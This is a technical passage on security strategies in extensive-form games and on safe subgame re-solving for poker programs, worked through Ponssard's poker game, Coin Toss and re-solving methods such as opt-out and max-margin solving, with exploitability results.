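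Suppose player 2 has just seen a large raise and wants to guarantee the smallest possible expected loss. In the worst case, player 1 raises only with High cards, and the mixture loses 5/3. Dropping loses 1 whatever the card, while calling with any positive probability loses more in that worst case. The conditional security level is therefore a loss of 1, and player 2 attains it only by always dropping. But if player 2 always drops, player 1 can exploit this by raising with every card.

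| Player 1 makes the large raise with | Always drop: cost after a raise | Always drop: cost per hand | Mixture: cost after a raise | Mixture: cost per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cards only | 1 | 1/2 | 5/3 | 5/6 |
| High cards and 2/3 of Low cards | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Every card | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Player 2's mixture looks worst after a raise by an opponent who seldom raises, but player 2 pays nothing in the hands where that opponent drops, and the two effects cancel over the whole game. A player 2 who keeps the expected loss after every raise to at most 1 gives up 1/6 per hand in the worst case.

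### What the branches secure together

Meeting the conditional level at every branch is still worth something. Let I₁, …, I_k be the information sets at which the player may make its first move, so that every play passes through at most one of them. Suppose σ meets the conditional level at each. Write P_τ(I_j) for the probability that chance and the others' strategies τ lead to I_j. This probability does not depend on σ, because the player has not moved yet. Write r(τ) for what the player earns on average from plays that end before it moves, counting all other plays as zero. Then for every τ,

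u(σ, τ) = r(τ) + Σ P_τ(I_j) × E[payoff | I_j] ≥ r(τ) + Σ P_τ(I_j) × m(I_j).

Let F be the lowest value that the right-hand side can take over all τ. Then σ guarantees at least F, so with v the security value of the whole game,

F ≤ g(σ) ≤ v.

In the poker game, F for player 2 corresponds to a cost of 1, which player 1 can impose by raising every hand, while the value corresponds to a cost of 5/6. The bound is loose because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. In one, player 1 always holds High after a raise, which makes calling dangerous. In the other, player 1 always raises, so player 2 pays most often. Chance deals High in only half of the hands, so a player 1 who always raises holds Low in the other half.

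Player 1 has the same problem, and there the cause is easier to see. With a High card it can guarantee 1 by raising, and with a Low card it can guarantee 0 by dropping. If it always does this, it never bluffs, and player 2 can drop after every raise. Player 1's guarantee is then the average of 1 and 0, which is 1/2 instead of 5/6. The two conditional levels are computed as if player 2 could drop when the card is High and call when it is Low, which player 2 could do only if it saw the card. Player 1's optimal strategy includes bluffing. Against a player 2 who called every raise, that strategy would average −4/3 on Low cards but win 3 on every High card, so the overall average would again be 5/6.

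Sometimes no strategy meets all the levels. If player 2 had to make a trivial move before the deal, such as sitting down, the start of the game would become one of player 2's information sets, with a conditional level of 5/6. Only always dropping meets the level after a large raise, but it loses 1 when measured from the start, so it misses the level there. The quantity that does add up across information sets also weights each one by how often chance and the opponents lead there.

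Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, study the same conflict for a decision-maker who knows only that the true probabilities belong to some set. In their simplest example, an agent must predict whether an outcome is 0 or 1. It knows that the outcome is 1 with probability 2/3, and it sees a signal whose connection to the outcome is unknown. Before the signal, the best cautious rule is to predict 1 regardless, which is wrong one time in three. After either signal, the probability that the outcome is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, given what the agent knows. The best cautious choice is then to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time, so the agent knows in advance that it will abandon the better rule.

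Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict with two games against a bookie who wants the agent to fail. The rule made in advance is optimal if the bookie must choose the probabilities before the signal appears, and tossing the coin is optimal if the bookie can choose them afterwards. The two approaches can differ a lot even when the signal is informative. In another of their examples, with its parameter set to 0.1, the bookie chooses between two distributions, each of which produces a different signal 90% of the time. Under both, the outcome is 1 nine times in ten after the common signal and one time in ten after the rare one. Always predicting 1 is therefore wrong 18% of the time under either distribution. An agent who recomputes after the signal cannot rule out that it was the rare one, so it tosses a coin and is wrong half the time.

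They prove that recomputing does no harm if the set of probabilities is rectangular. This means that any overall distribution of signals from the set can be combined with any conditional distributions from the set, chosen separately for each signal. Every rule that is optimal after each signal is then also optimal in advance. The set in the poker game is not rectangular, because an opponent who raises every hand cannot hold High at every raise. When all past moves are public, an opponent's behaviour at one position does not restrict its behaviour at another, so backward induction works.

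### Planning before play and choosing during it

Aumann and Maschler started this discussion in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*. The usual argument for minimax play in a game of several moves is that security strategies make sense in a two-player zero-sum payoff table, that one can turn any game tree into a table of whole strategies, and that under perfect recall the resulting mixtures correspond to randomising move by move. By this argument, poker players should follow their security strategies. Aumann and Maschler offered examples that they believed cast doubt on this conclusion.

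*Nash Equilibrium vs. Maximin Strategy* (Kono, 2013) describes one of their examples, in which a chance move determines whether player 1 gets to act. Player 2 always acts and never learns the result of the chance move. In a zero-sum version with simple numbers, a fair coin decides whether the two play matching pennies for a stake of 1, which player 1 wins if the sides match. If they do not play, player 2 still chooses a side, and player 1 gets 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Only player 1 knows whether they are playing matching pennies.

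If player 1 shows heads with probability q when the pennies game is on, it earns q on average against heads and 1/2 − q against tails. Its security strategy is therefore q = 1/4, which guarantees 1/4. But once player 1 knows that the pennies game is on, q = 1/2 would guarantee 0 there, while q = 1/4 risks an average loss of 1/2. The best q also depends on the odds of the chance move. If the pennies game came up four times in five, q would be 7/16. According to Kono, Aumann and Maschler found it strange that player 1 should care about these odds when it already knows the result.

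Player 2 does not know the result, though, so player 2's best choice depends on the odds. Showing tails saves player 2 money whenever the pennies game is off, so player 1 has to favour tails to make player 2 lose money by showing tails when the game is on. If player 1 chose heads and tails with equal probability, player 2 would always show tails and hold player 1's expected payoff at the start of the game to 0. Kono prefers the strategy recomputed at the information set, partly because player 1 can find it without knowing player 2's payoffs. In this version, player 1 loses the whole value of the game by using that strategy.

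The argument continued in *Management Science* for two more years. P. T. Taylor replied in 1972 with a note, calling minimax "rehabilitated" in its title. In *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, Davis (1974) noted that Aumann and Maschler had questioned matters long considered settled. Maschler and Aumann (1974) answered both in *Response to Taylor's “Resolution of a Paradox”*.

At the start of a zero-sum game, optimal strategies are both best responses to each other and security strategies. Ponssard (1974), in *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form*, pointed out that at a later information set that optimal play reaches, only the best-response property is certain to hold. The paper explains that if the player had a better reply there against the opponent's optimal strategy, switching to it would also raise the player's payoff from the start, which is impossible.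 After a large raise by an optimal player 1, player 2's mixture loses 1 and no reply loses less, but the mixture can lose more against other opponents. Ponssard concluded that the minimax principle applies to the "static" game, in which players choose whole strategies once, and noted that von Neumann and Morgenstern had described their own theory as static.

For a player with a single forecast, planning and choosing never conflict. *Rational Planning in Multistage Games* (Battigalli, 2026) shows that in finite games with public moves, a player who holds one probabilistic conjecture about the others gets the same answer from checking single moves, working backwards and optimising at every point. The conflict arises when a player instead assumes a new worst case at each information set. Reconsidering in this way can lose more, even though player 2 has seen the raise by then. If player 2 fixes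 its mixture before the hand and has a machine carry it out, it pays at most 5/6 on average. If it reconsiders after every raise and cautiously drops, it pays 1 once player 1 notices.

A player who will play a single hand and has already seen the raise may object that averages over hands that did not happen are irrelevant. The minimax theorem does not answer this objection. Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1990), in *A Neo2Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, gave axioms under which a person ranks zero-sum games by their value, but warned that ranking games this way does not automatically justify playing the maxmin strategies. The plan made at the start is still right for a player who wants a guarantee for the whole game.

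### A raise that should not happen

Player 2's reply to the small raise is harder to justify. An optimal player 1 never makes that raise, so the best-response argument doesn't determine the reply. To keep the small raise unattractive, player 2 has to call it between half and two-thirds of the time. If player 2 called less often, player 1 would profit from small raises with Low cards, and if more often, with High cards.

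Suppose player 1 makes a small raise anyway. Player 2 can lose at most 1 by dropping, but could lose 3/2 on average by calling half the time. Randomising is a best reply only if dropping and calling have the same expected loss, which requires that 2h − (1 − h) = 1, where h is the probability that player 1 has a High card. This gives h = 2/3, so player 1 must make this mistake exactly twice as often with High as with Low. Player 2 knows only that player 1 made a mistake, and Ponssard asked whether a mistake could be "optimal".

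He considered reading the reply as a threat that deters player 1 from small raises. But once player 1 has raised, the threat has failed, and in a game played once player 2 has no reason to carry it out. In the later paper he added that threats have no place in a zero-sum game and that any real power to commit should be part of the rules. He then tried requiring player 1 to reach every information set of player 2 with at least a small probability ε. As ε goes to zero, player 2's response to the small raise converges to dropping with probability 4/9 and calling with probability 5/9. The mistake then lowers player 1's expected payoff by exactly 1/9 with either card.

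Other ways of modelling the mistake lead to different replies. In a revised version of the paper, *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form*, Ponssard (1974) lowered the chance of a High card to 1/3 and compared three models of the mistake. Under these, player 2 drops after a small raise with probability 1/3, 7/15 or 4/9. All three replies are part of security strategies for the whole game, so player 2 cannot choose between them by comparing guarantees at the start.

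If player 2 instead forms its own opinion of how the mistake came about, it will almost always strictly prefer one action. It will call if it thinks the probability of High is below 2/3 and drop if it thinks the probability is above 2/3. But if player 1 knew this, it could profit from small raises, which would then no longer be mistakes. Ponssard described player 2 as choosing whether to treat its opponent as tricky or stupid.

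Rothe (2011), in *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium in Extensive Games*, proposes that players reason in terms of equilibrium on the expected path and in terms of the worst case after a deviation, which they take as evidence of irrationality. His example shows the same feedback, so even a theory like this has to ensure that caution after a deviation does not encourage deviations. An entrant can take a sure 2 or enter a second stage, where it has a dominant move. The other player can then play safe for 0, or try for 1 at the risk of losing 99 if the entrant does not choose its dominant move. If entering proved irrationality, the other player would play safe and the entrant would earn 3, so entering would be rational after all. In Rothe's solution, the other player takes the risk half the time and a rational entrant enters occasionally, about 10% of the time if the chance of irrationality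 is one in a thousand.

### Beliefs and sequential rationality

Subgame-perfect equilibrium usually rules out bad plans at positions that play should not reach, but it rules out nothing here. The poker game's only subgame is the whole game, because any smaller one would separate the two cards that player 2 cannot tell apart. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore subgame-perfect, whatever the reason for player 2's reply to a small raise.

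To judge that reply, we have to specify what player 2 believes about the card. An assessment consists of a strategy for each player and, for each information set, a probability for every position in it. It is sequentially rational if, at every information set, the mover's strategy from there on is a best response to the others' strategies, given the mover's beliefs there. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, also requires the beliefs to be consistent. Consistent beliefs are the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives when every player makes every available move with some small positive probability.

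After a large raise, Bayes' rule gives player 2 a belief of 3/5 that player 1 has a High card. After a small raise, consistency permits any belief, because player 1's small probabilities of making that raise by mistake with High and with Low can have any ratio. Only a belief of 2/3 makes the equilibrium reply rational, so whoever computes the equilibrium picks that one. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects that beliefs at unreached information sets can be largely arbitrary and yet determine what players do. He calls an equilibrium agnostic if it is sequentially rational under every consistent belief. Ponssard's game has no such equilibrium, because player 2's only best reply to a small raise is to drop if player 1 has High and to call if player 1 has Low.

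Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996), in *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, proved that the one-shot deviation principle carries over to sequential rationality, with each change of move judged by the player's beliefs at that information set. Their proof needs only preconsistency, a weak form of consistency which requires that when a player moves again, its new beliefs follow from its earlier beliefs and the others' strategies by Bayes' rule wherever possible. A player may therefore start with an odd belief after an unexpected move, but it may not later change that belief without new information. Andrés Perea later weakened the condition further, according to *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (Graf, Engesser and Nebel, 2024).

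Graf and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong when a player moves at two information sets and its beliefs at the second do not follow from those at the first. Changing its move at the second set would lower its expected payoff from 2 to 0 by its beliefs there, but raise it from 1 to 2 by its beliefs at the first. No single move looks wrong when the player makes it, but from the first information set the player would want to change its plan.

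Preconsistency has the role here that memory had in the example of the absent-minded driver, who could not choose a different move at each junction. Each player's strategy is still tested only against the strategies that the assessment assigns to the others. Player 2's mixture passes this test with a belief of 3/5 after a large raise, but it loses 5/3 there against a player 1 who never bluffs.

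## Replacing part of a strategy without weakening the whole

In Ponssard's poker game, player 2 gave up part of the game's value by working out a new reply after each raise. Poker programs still have a good reason to work out new replies, because their games can be too large to solve at once. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game in which players choose their own bet sizes, has about 10^161 decision points. Programmers therefore solve a simplified game and use the result as a blueprint, a complete strategy computed in advance. During play, the program can then re-solve, which means computing a finer strategy for the part of the game it has reached and following that strategy from there on. The new strategy can look better within that part but lower the payoff that the whole strategy guarantees.

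In this section, a part of a game is a set of positions that is complete in two ways. If a position is in the set, so is every position that can follow it and every position that either player cannot tell apart from it. In poker, such a part usually starts from all positions with the same bets and shared cards. Researchers also call it a subgame, but unlike the subgames of the first section, it can begin at many positions at once. Until the discussion of three or more players at the end, the games below have two players with opposed interests and perfect recall.

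### Coin Toss

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains the problem with a game called Coin Toss. Only player 1 sees the result of a fair coin toss. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns 1/2 with Heads and −1/2 with Tails, or play on. If player 1 plays on, player 2 can guess the side or forfeit. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong or if player 2 forfeits.

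Suppose player 2 guesses Heads with probability p and never forfeits. Playing on then earns player 1 an average of 1 − 2p with Heads and 2p − 1 with Tails. If p is at least 1/4, player 1 does best to sell Heads and play on with Tails, for an average of

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × (2p − 1) = p − 1/4.

If p is below 1/4, player 1 does better to play on with Heads and sell Tails, which earns 1/4 − p. So player 2 should guess Heads 25% of the time and Tails 75% of the time, which concedes 0. It cannot do better, because player 1 can always average 0 by selling. (A later passage of the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

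The 25% probability of guessing Heads depends on what player 1 would get by selling. If selling paid −1/2 with Heads and 1/2 with Tails, player 2 should guess Heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing part of the game would be unchanged. Player 2 therefore cannot find the right probability by studying only that part.

Brown and Sandholm's example starts from a poor blueprint, in which player 2 guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the rest of the time. Playing on is worth 0 to player 1 with Heads and 1/2 with Tails. Player 1's best response is to sell with Heads and play on with Tails, which earns 1/2.

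Re-solving player 2's strategy on the assumption that player 1 has followed the blueprint so far, called naive re-solving below, makes the strategy worse in this game. In the blueprint, player 1 plays on with three-quarters of its Heads and half of its Tails, so when it plays on, the coin shows Heads with probability 3/5. Against those odds, player 2 should always guess Heads. But a player 1 who knows this will sell Heads and play on only with Tails, for an average of 3/4.

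Naive re-solving can produce an exploitable strategy even when the blueprint is an equilibrium. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) describes rock-paper-scissors as a game in which player 1 moves first without showing its choice. If player 1 chooses each move with probability 1/3, every reply earns player 2 an average of 0, so naive re-solving may have player 2 always choose rock. Player 1 can then switch to paper and win every time.

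### What the opponent could earn from where it stands

At the re-solving player's own information sets, the worst cases behind the conditional security levels could contradict each other. This problem does not arise at the opponent's information sets. The opponent knows its own past moves, so the odds of the positions it cannot tell apart depend only on chance and on the re-solving player's earlier moves. The re-solving player knows its own strategy, so it can calculate these odds.

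The counterfactual best-response value of an opponent's information set I is the most that the opponent can earn on average by playing on optimally from I, supposing that it had tried to get there:

c(I) = max over τ of E[opponent's payoff | play reaches I].

The value is called "counterfactual" because it supposes that the opponent goes to I, which a sensible opponent might never do. In Coin Toss, player 1 enters the guessing part at one of two information sets, one for each side of the coin. Under the blueprint, the counterfactual best-response values of these sets are 0 for Heads and 1/2 for Tails.

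These values show how a change in one part affects the whole game. Let σ be the blueprint, and let σ′ be the same strategy with new play inside one part. Write c(I) and c′(I) for the opponent's counterfactual best-response values against σ and σ′, at each information set I through which the opponent can enter the part. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove that if c′(I) is at most c(I) at every such I, then

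g(σ′) − g(σ) ≥ Σ P(I) × [c(I) − c′(I)].

P(I) is the probability that play reaches I when the resolver uses σ′ and the opponent uses a best response to it. (The paper's formula includes only the opponent's share of this probability, which is correct if the values themselves already contain the share of chance and the resolver.)

The proof compares two pairs of strategies. The first pair is σ′ and the opponent's best response to it, τ, which gives the resolver g(σ′) by definition. The second pair is σ and an opponent strategy that follows τ until the part begins, then switches to the best reply to σ. Both pairs agree outside the part, so they reach each I equally often. From I onwards, the opponent earns c′(I) in the first pair and c(I) in the second, so the resolver earns Σ P(I) × [c(I) − c′(I)] more in the first. The resolver earns at least g(σ) in the second pair, because no opponent can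 push the payoff of σ lower, so g(σ′) − g(σ) is at least Σ P(I) × [c(I) − c′(I)].

The proof never uses the condition that no c′(I) exceeds c(I). The condition only ensures that no term in the sum is negative, which is sufficient but not necessary to keep the guarantee from falling. In Coin Toss, the optimal guess violates the condition by raising the value of playing on with Heads from 0 to 1/2, but it still improves the guarantee because it lowers the value with Tails from 1/2 to −1/2.

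The improvement also depends on the weights P(I). If player 2 guesses Heads with probability 5/8, playing on earns player 1 −1/4 with Heads and 1/4 with Tails, which is 1/4 less than before in each case. But player 1 now sells Heads, so only the reduction with Tails counts. Tails comes up half the time, so player 2's guarantee improves by 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and player 1's best-response value falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

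### Regret adds up over information sets as well

Most programs compute their blueprints, and the new strategies for each part, with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which also relies on a sum over information sets. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). The program plays the game against itself for many rounds. A player's overall regret is how much more the player would have won per round, on average, by using the best single strategy in hindsight instead of the strategies actually used.

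For each move at each information set I, the program also records how much the player would have gained on average by always making that move at I and changing nothing else. Gains are weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to I. The largest of these averages is the immediate counterfactual regret at I. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that overall regret is at most the sum of these regrets across all information sets, counting negative ones as zero.

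This follows from applying the performance difference lemma to each round. The lemma's weight for each information set multiplies a factor for the player's own moves by a factor for everyone else's. The player's own factor depends only on the new strategy, so it is the same in every round, and one can add up the gains across rounds at each information set separately. That factor is at most 1, and no move at I gains more in total than the best one, which gives the bound.

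The program can therefore reduce overall regret by working on each information set in isolation. At each one, it chooses moves in proportion to their positive regrets. If the regrets are 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding, it raises with probability 3/4 and calls with probability 1/4. After T rounds, overall regret is at most

(range of payoffs) × (number of the player's information sets) × √(moves per information set) / √T.

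If both players' regrets are below ε, then the average of each player's strategies guarantees that player the value of the game to within 2ε. Zinkevich and colleagues solved a simplified poker game with 1.65 × 10^12 positions this way. After two billion rounds, the resulting strategies were exploitable in that game by 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand.

Neither sum alone makes a local improvement safe. The regret bound applies to the average strategy after both players have adapted to each other, and the theorem about parts requires the new play to limit the opponent's value at every entrance to the replaced part. Burch and colleagues found a way to enforce that requirement.

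### Re-solving with an opt-out

Their method gives the opponent a hypothetical way out of the part:

1. For every information set at which the opponent can enter the part, calculate its counterfactual best-response value against the blueprint.
2. Build an auxiliary game that starts with a random draw of a position where the part begins. Weight each position by the probability that chance and the resolver's earlier moves lead there, and leave out the opponent's moves.
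3. Let the opponent choose, knowing only its own information, between entering the part and opting out for the value from step 1.
4. Solve the auxiliary game, use the resolver's strategy inside the part, and discard the opponent's.

The opponent can always opt out, so it earns at least the blueprint values. It cannot earn more in equilibrium, because the resolver could keep the blueprint. The resolver's equilibrium strategy must therefore make entering worth no more than opting out at every information set. By the theorem above, the whole strategy then guarantees at least as much as before. This also holds when the program re-solves many parts independently.

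When the opt-outs are worth 0 for Heads and 1/2 for Tails, player 2 in Coin Toss must guess Heads at least half the time and Tails at least a quarter. If it never forfeits, it guesses Heads with probability between 1/2 and 3/4 and concedes between 1/4 and 1/2. The blueprint also meets both requirements, so the method may return it unchanged, including its forfeits.

In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium blueprint gives three opt-outs worth 0. Equal probabilities are the only reply that keeps the opponent's payoff at or below 0 for each of rock, paper and scissors, so the method recovers the equilibrium exactly. The method's original purpose was to let a program store a few numbers at the start of each part, discard the strategy and reconstruct it when needed.

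Burch and colleagues tested this on Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, two betting rounds and 936 information sets. They started from a nearly perfect equilibrium, deleted the second round and re-solved it. With the opt-out, exploitability fell towards zero as the solver ran longer, but with naive re-solving it levelled off at about 0.080 chips per hand. They also tried to improve a blueprint that was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand because it treated some different cards as the same. The opt-out method reduced its exploitability to between 0.23 and 0.29, while naive re-solving left it at 0.39. Against the original blueprint, however, naive re-solving won about 0.004 chips per hand more than the opt-out method.

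They also combined the opt-out with CFR in an algorithm called CFR-D, which stores a strategy only for the early part of the game. In every iteration it solves each later part afresh, passes the resulting values back and discards the solution. This adds one term to the regret bound, the number of entrances to the later parts times the largest error in solving them. They calculated that two-player limit hold'em would need less than 16 GB of memory this way, compared with over 200 TB for a complete strategy, but the running time grows much faster as the target error shrinks.

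### Max-margin solving and reach-based solving

Re-solving with an opt-out keeps the opponent from gaining but does not lower the opponent's values further. Max-margin solving, which Moravčík and colleagues introduced in 2016, does lower them. The margin at an information set I is c(I) − c′(I), the amount by which the new strategy lowers the opponent's value there, and the method maximises the smallest margin. To do this with an algorithm such as CFR, one subtracts the blueprint value c(I) from all payoffs that follow I and lets the opponent choose which information set to enter.

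In Coin Toss, the margins are 2p − 1 for Heads and 3/2 − 2p for Tails. Both equal 1/4 at p = 5/8, so player 2 concedes 3/8. The method gives Heads as much weight as Tails, although a good player 1 would sell Heads.

Reach-based solving, Brown and Sandholm's addition, accounts for what the opponent gave up on the way to the part. Under the blueprint, player 1 can sell Heads for 1/2 but gets 0 by playing on, so playing on with Heads is a gift of 1/2, in the sense used earlier but measured against the blueprint. Player 2 can let the value of playing on with Heads rise to 1/2 without giving player 1 a reason to prefer it to selling. Reach-based solving therefore adds the gift to the blueprint value, raising the target for Heads from 0 to 1/2 and leaving the target for Tails at 1/2.

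| Player 2's strategy in the guessing part | Probability of guessing Heads | Conceded to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 (forfeits 1/4) | 1/2 |
| Naive re-solving | 1 | 3/4 |
| Opt-out | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Max-margin | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Opt-out with gifts | 1/4 to 3/4 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Optimal | 1/4 | 0 |

The ranges assume that player 2 never forfeits. With gifts, the opt-out method allows the optimal guess but also much worse ones. Max-margin with gifts picks a single strategy, which is better than the one it picks without gifts but still not optimal.

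### Dividing a gift among several parts

A gift can offset only a limited loss, and a program that re-solves several parts may use the same gift more than once. Brown and Sandholm change Coin Toss so that, after player 1 plays on, a public coin flip chooses between two identical guessing parts. The blueprint guesses each side half the time in both. Playing on is then worth 0 with either coin, selling Heads is worth 1/2, and player 1 can win 1/4 on average against the blueprint.

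Suppose player 2 re-solves only one of the parts. Play reaches that part half the time, so Heads can be worth as much as 1 there without making playing on worth more than selling. Player 2 can therefore always guess Tails there, which reduces the concession in that part to 0.

If player 2 applies the same reasoning to both parts, it counts the gift twice. Always guessing Tails in both makes playing on with Heads worth 1, and the concession returns to 1/4. The result can be worse if forfeiting is allowed, because player 2 can meet the same targets by guessing Tails half the time and forfeiting the other half in both parts. Player 1 then earns 1 with Heads and 0 with Tails by playing on, an average of 1/2, twice what the blueprint conceded. If the target for Heads is 1/2 in each part, playing on with Heads cannot be worth more than 1/2, and the concession cannot exceed 1/4.

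Although the program re-solves only the part that play reaches, it would re-solve any other part that play reached, so an opponent who knows the method faces a strategy in which every part has changed. The gift can be divided unequally among the parts, as long as the increases, weighted by the probability of each part, do not add up to more than the gift.

A gift calculated from the blueprint may also be too large, for example if player 2 would re-solve the selling branch too and thereby reduce the value of selling Heads to 1/4. Using it would still be safe relative to the blueprint, but an expected improvement might disappear. In their experiments, Brown and Sandholm therefore count only gifts that the opponent could have avoided by a move that ends the game at once, because re-solving cannot change those payoffs.

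### What the methods achieved in poker

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in three reduced versions of no-limit hold'em. Two end after the flop, the first three shared cards, and differ in the number of bet sizes. The third ends after the turn, the fourth shared card. To make the blueprints, they grouped the card combinations of the last betting round into buckets and treated all those in a bucket alike. In the flop games, they sorted 1,286,792 information sets for each betting sequence into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 buckets. They then re-solved the last round without buckets. The table shows some of the results in thousandths of a big blind, a compulsory first bet, per hand (mbb/h).

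| | Small flop game, 30,000 buckets | Large flop game, 200 buckets | Large flop game, 30,000 buckets | Turn game, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 9.128 | 283.7 | 41.41 | 345.5 |
| Naive | 0.5514 | 65.59 | 396.8 | 79.34 |
| Opt-out | 5.407 | 179.6 | 23.11 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 4.343 | 134.7 | 19.50 | 234.4 |
| Max-margin with divided gifts | 4.147 | 134.0 | 18.80 | 233.5 |
| Max-margin with undivided gifts | 2.588 | 130.3 | 16.41 | 175.5 |
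| Opt-out with estimated values | 2.423 | 52.62 | 30.09 | 76.44 |
| Estimates, ranges and divided gifts | 2.258 | 49.33 | 9.840 | 72.59 |

Naive re-solving beat every method with a safety guarantee in eight of the nine settings tested. In the large flop game with 30,000 buckets, however, it raised the blueprint's exploitability from 41.41 mbb/h to almost ten times that. A good blueprint does not by itself explain the failure, since naive re-solving did extremely well in the small game with the same number of buckets. A program usually cannot measure its own exploitability in a large game, so it could not detect whether naive re-solving had helped or hurt.

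Dividing the gifts made them almost useless, because each one was split among 1,755 different flops and many of the shares were wasted. Using undivided gifts gave up the guarantee but did better in all nine settings. In a separate test, multiplying the gifts by about 1,000 gave the lowest exploitability, but multiplying them by 100,000 was worse than ignoring gifts altogether.

The methods in the last two rows replace exact blueprint values, which are poor targets if the blueprint is poor, with estimates of what the opponent would earn if both sides played well. A simplified game can give good estimates even when its strategies are poor. In one flop game, a simplification with 0.02% of the full game's size produced strategies exploitable for 112 and 21 mbb/h, but its estimate of the game's value was 35 mbb/h, close to the true value of 37. If every estimate is within Δ of the value under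 the best strategy that re-solving could reach, max-margin solving gets within 2Δ of that strategy's exploitability, provided all moves are public. This guarantee is no longer relative to the blueprint.

The method in the final row also treats each estimate as a range. Suppose the opponent's estimated values at two entrances are 1 and 10. One strategy would reduce them to 0.99 and 9.99, and another would change them to 1.01 and 0. The strict methods reject the second strategy because it raises the first value by 0.01, although that increase is probably smaller than the error in the estimate. Drawing the opt-out payoffs at random around the estimates, and showing them only to the opponent, makes the second strategy acceptable.

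Brown and Sandholm also used re-solving to answer bets that the blueprint did not include. The usual approach, which treats such a bet as the nearest one in the blueprint, was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/h in their test. Max-margin re-solving with divided gifts reduced this to 119.1. Their program Libratus did this after each unfamiliar bet in the later rounds, and in January 2017 it beat four leading professionals by 147 mbb/h over 120,000 hands.

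When a program re-solves repeatedly within one hand, each new calculation has to start from the values and strategies of the previous one. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) make this a condition of safety in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, which extends opt-outs to games too large for an explicit tree. A small neural network chooses for the opponent whether to enter or opt out, while the main network keeps training on the part of the game that play has reached. With this extra training, their program won over 80% of Battleship games against the same program without it. The opt-out payoffs are again estimates, so the strict guarantee does not apply.

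Another method adds a penalty for moving away from the blueprint. If the two players' blueprints are exploitable by ε in total, the penalty has weight η, and payoffs are at most R in absolute value, then solving the whole game with the penalty gives strategies exploitable by at most ε + R√(4ε/η). With ε = 0.01 and R = η = 1, this bound is 0.21, so it can be loose. When the program re-solves only one part of the game, exploitability in the whole game can exceed the bound.

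### Why a larger margin can be worse

For years, researchers generally regarded max-margin solving as an improvement on the plain opt-out. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) compared both with naive re-solving on about 2,000 parts of no-limit hold'em, starting from a strong program from the 2014 computer poker competition. Naive re-solving produced largely negative margins, the opt-out produced positive ones, and max-margin solving produced much larger ones. This is weak evidence for ranking the methods, because max-margin solving is designed to maximise the margin. The developers of DeepStack, another 2017 poker program, had found the plain opt-out better in early experiments, and a common explanation was that their estimated values were inaccurate.

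Kubíček and colleagues show that max-margin solving can be worse even with exact values. In their example, the opponent secretly chooses heads or tails, and the resolver then names a side or forfeits. The resolver gets 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −1 for forfeiting. The blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise names heads, so it earns 0 against heads and −1/2 against tails.

The best strategy names each side half the time and guarantees 1/2. It improves on the blueprint by 1/2 against heads and by 1 against tails, so its smallest margin is 1/2. Max-margin solving instead names heads with probability 3/4. This improves on the blueprint by 3/4 in both cases but guarantees only 1/4, because the blueprint was worse against tails than against heads and equal improvements leave that gap unchanged.

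The opt-out method permits the best strategy here. Every solution of the max-margin problem also solves the opt-out problem, which may have other solutions that are better or worse. The result therefore depends on which solution the solver returns. The auxiliary game does not determine this, because an opponent who opts out never plays against the strategy inside the part.

The remedy, borrowed from sequential equilibrium, is to require the opponent to enter the part with at least a tiny probability at every entrance. The resolver must then play sensibly everywhere inside. The proportions of these small probabilities, called the prior, can come from the blueprint's forecast of the opponent. The forecast is used only to choose among strategies that already satisfy the opt-outs, so it does not reduce safety.

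They tested this on Leduc hold'em and on small versions of Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards, and liar's dice. For each game they used 25 blueprints from different stages of CFR training and 20 generated at random. Adding a prior did not raise exploitability and often lowered it, sometimes by more than half. Without a prior, max-margin solving was often better than the opt-out. With the blueprint as the prior, the opt-out was better in Leduc and did about as well as naive re-solving. Naive re-solving did well when the blueprint was poor and got worse as the blueprint improved.

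The refined method depends on a good prior. In the blueprint for Coin Toss, player 1 plays on more often with Heads than with Tails. In the refined solution, player 2 therefore guesses Heads with probability 3/4, the most the opt-outs allow, and concedes 1/2. This is safe, but no better than the blueprint and worse than max-margin solving.

Neither method can always find the best continuation. If the blueprint in rock-paper-scissors is to play rock every time, the opponent's values are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. Playing rock every time is the only strategy that holds scissors to −1, so the opt-out and max-margin methods both return the blueprint. An opponent who could have chosen paper gives up 1 by choosing rock and 2 by choosing scissors. Giving full credit for these gifts makes all three targets 1, and max-margin solving then gives a strategy that plays each move with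 equal probability.

### Three or more players

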